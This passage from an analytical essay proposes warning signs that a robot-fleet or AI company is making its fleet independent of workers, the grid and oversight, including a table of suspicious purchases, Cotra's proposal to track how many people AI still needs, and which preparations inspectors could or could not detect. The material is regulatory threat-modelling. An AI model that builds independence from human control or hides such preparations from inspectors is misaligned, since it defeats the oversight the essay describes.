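Companies would make their fleets somewhat less dependent on human workers just to save money. At $29 an hour, 1,400 full-time depot workers cost about $84 million a year in wages, so Waymo would want to automate that work even if it never expected a conflict with a government.

Independence from the grid is harder to justify. A solar plant connected to the grid can save money, because the company can sell surplus power and buy power at night. A plant that has to run the fleet alone needs large batteries and extra panels for winter, and much of its summer output is wasted. The main benefit would be avoiding rare outages, which a few rented generators would usually do more cheaply.

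Storing parts is cheap, but making them can require very expensive factories. If reducers cost $200 each, the 30,000 in the example would cost $6 million, or 2 percent of the price of 10,000 robots at $30,000 each. An advanced chip factory costs over $10 billion, and a fleet that wore out 500 computers a year would use almost none of its capacity. A company that wanted independence for one fleet would therefore store chips rather than make them. A very large AI company might be an exception. Cotra expects such companies to take over stages of chip production if their suppliers automate too slowly, and they could do this purely for profit.

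Spending that makes no commercial sense would be better evidence of a company's intentions.

| Purchase or decision | Ordinary reason | What would make it suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Backup power | Blackouts lasting hours or days | Weeks of fuel at most depots, or solar plants built to run them without the grid |
| Spare parts | Late deliveries | Many years' supply of parts that rarely fail |
| Buying a maker of reducers or magnets | Lower prices and steady supply | Continuing to make parts at a loss when others sell them for less |
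| Replacing the last technicians | Lower wage costs | Robots that cost more than the people they replace |
| A private radio network | Better coverage | Coverage of whole cities, and software that no longer stops disconnected robots |

An innocent company might do any one of these things because its managers worry about, say, earthquakes or a trade war, but several together would be harder to explain. A regulator could also ask each company every year how long its fleet would run without each kind of support, and look into sudden increases. In Asterisk, Cotra proposes something similar for AI as a whole, by mapping everything that keeps the systems running and tracking how many people are still needed to do it.

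Some preparations would be much easier to hide than others. The 10,000 humanoids in the example would need about 80 acres of solar panels in a sunny place, which inspectors could find from the air. A five-year supply of their main computers would be about 2,500 circuit boards, which could fit in a van. Officials would probably learn about the boards only from the supplier's records.
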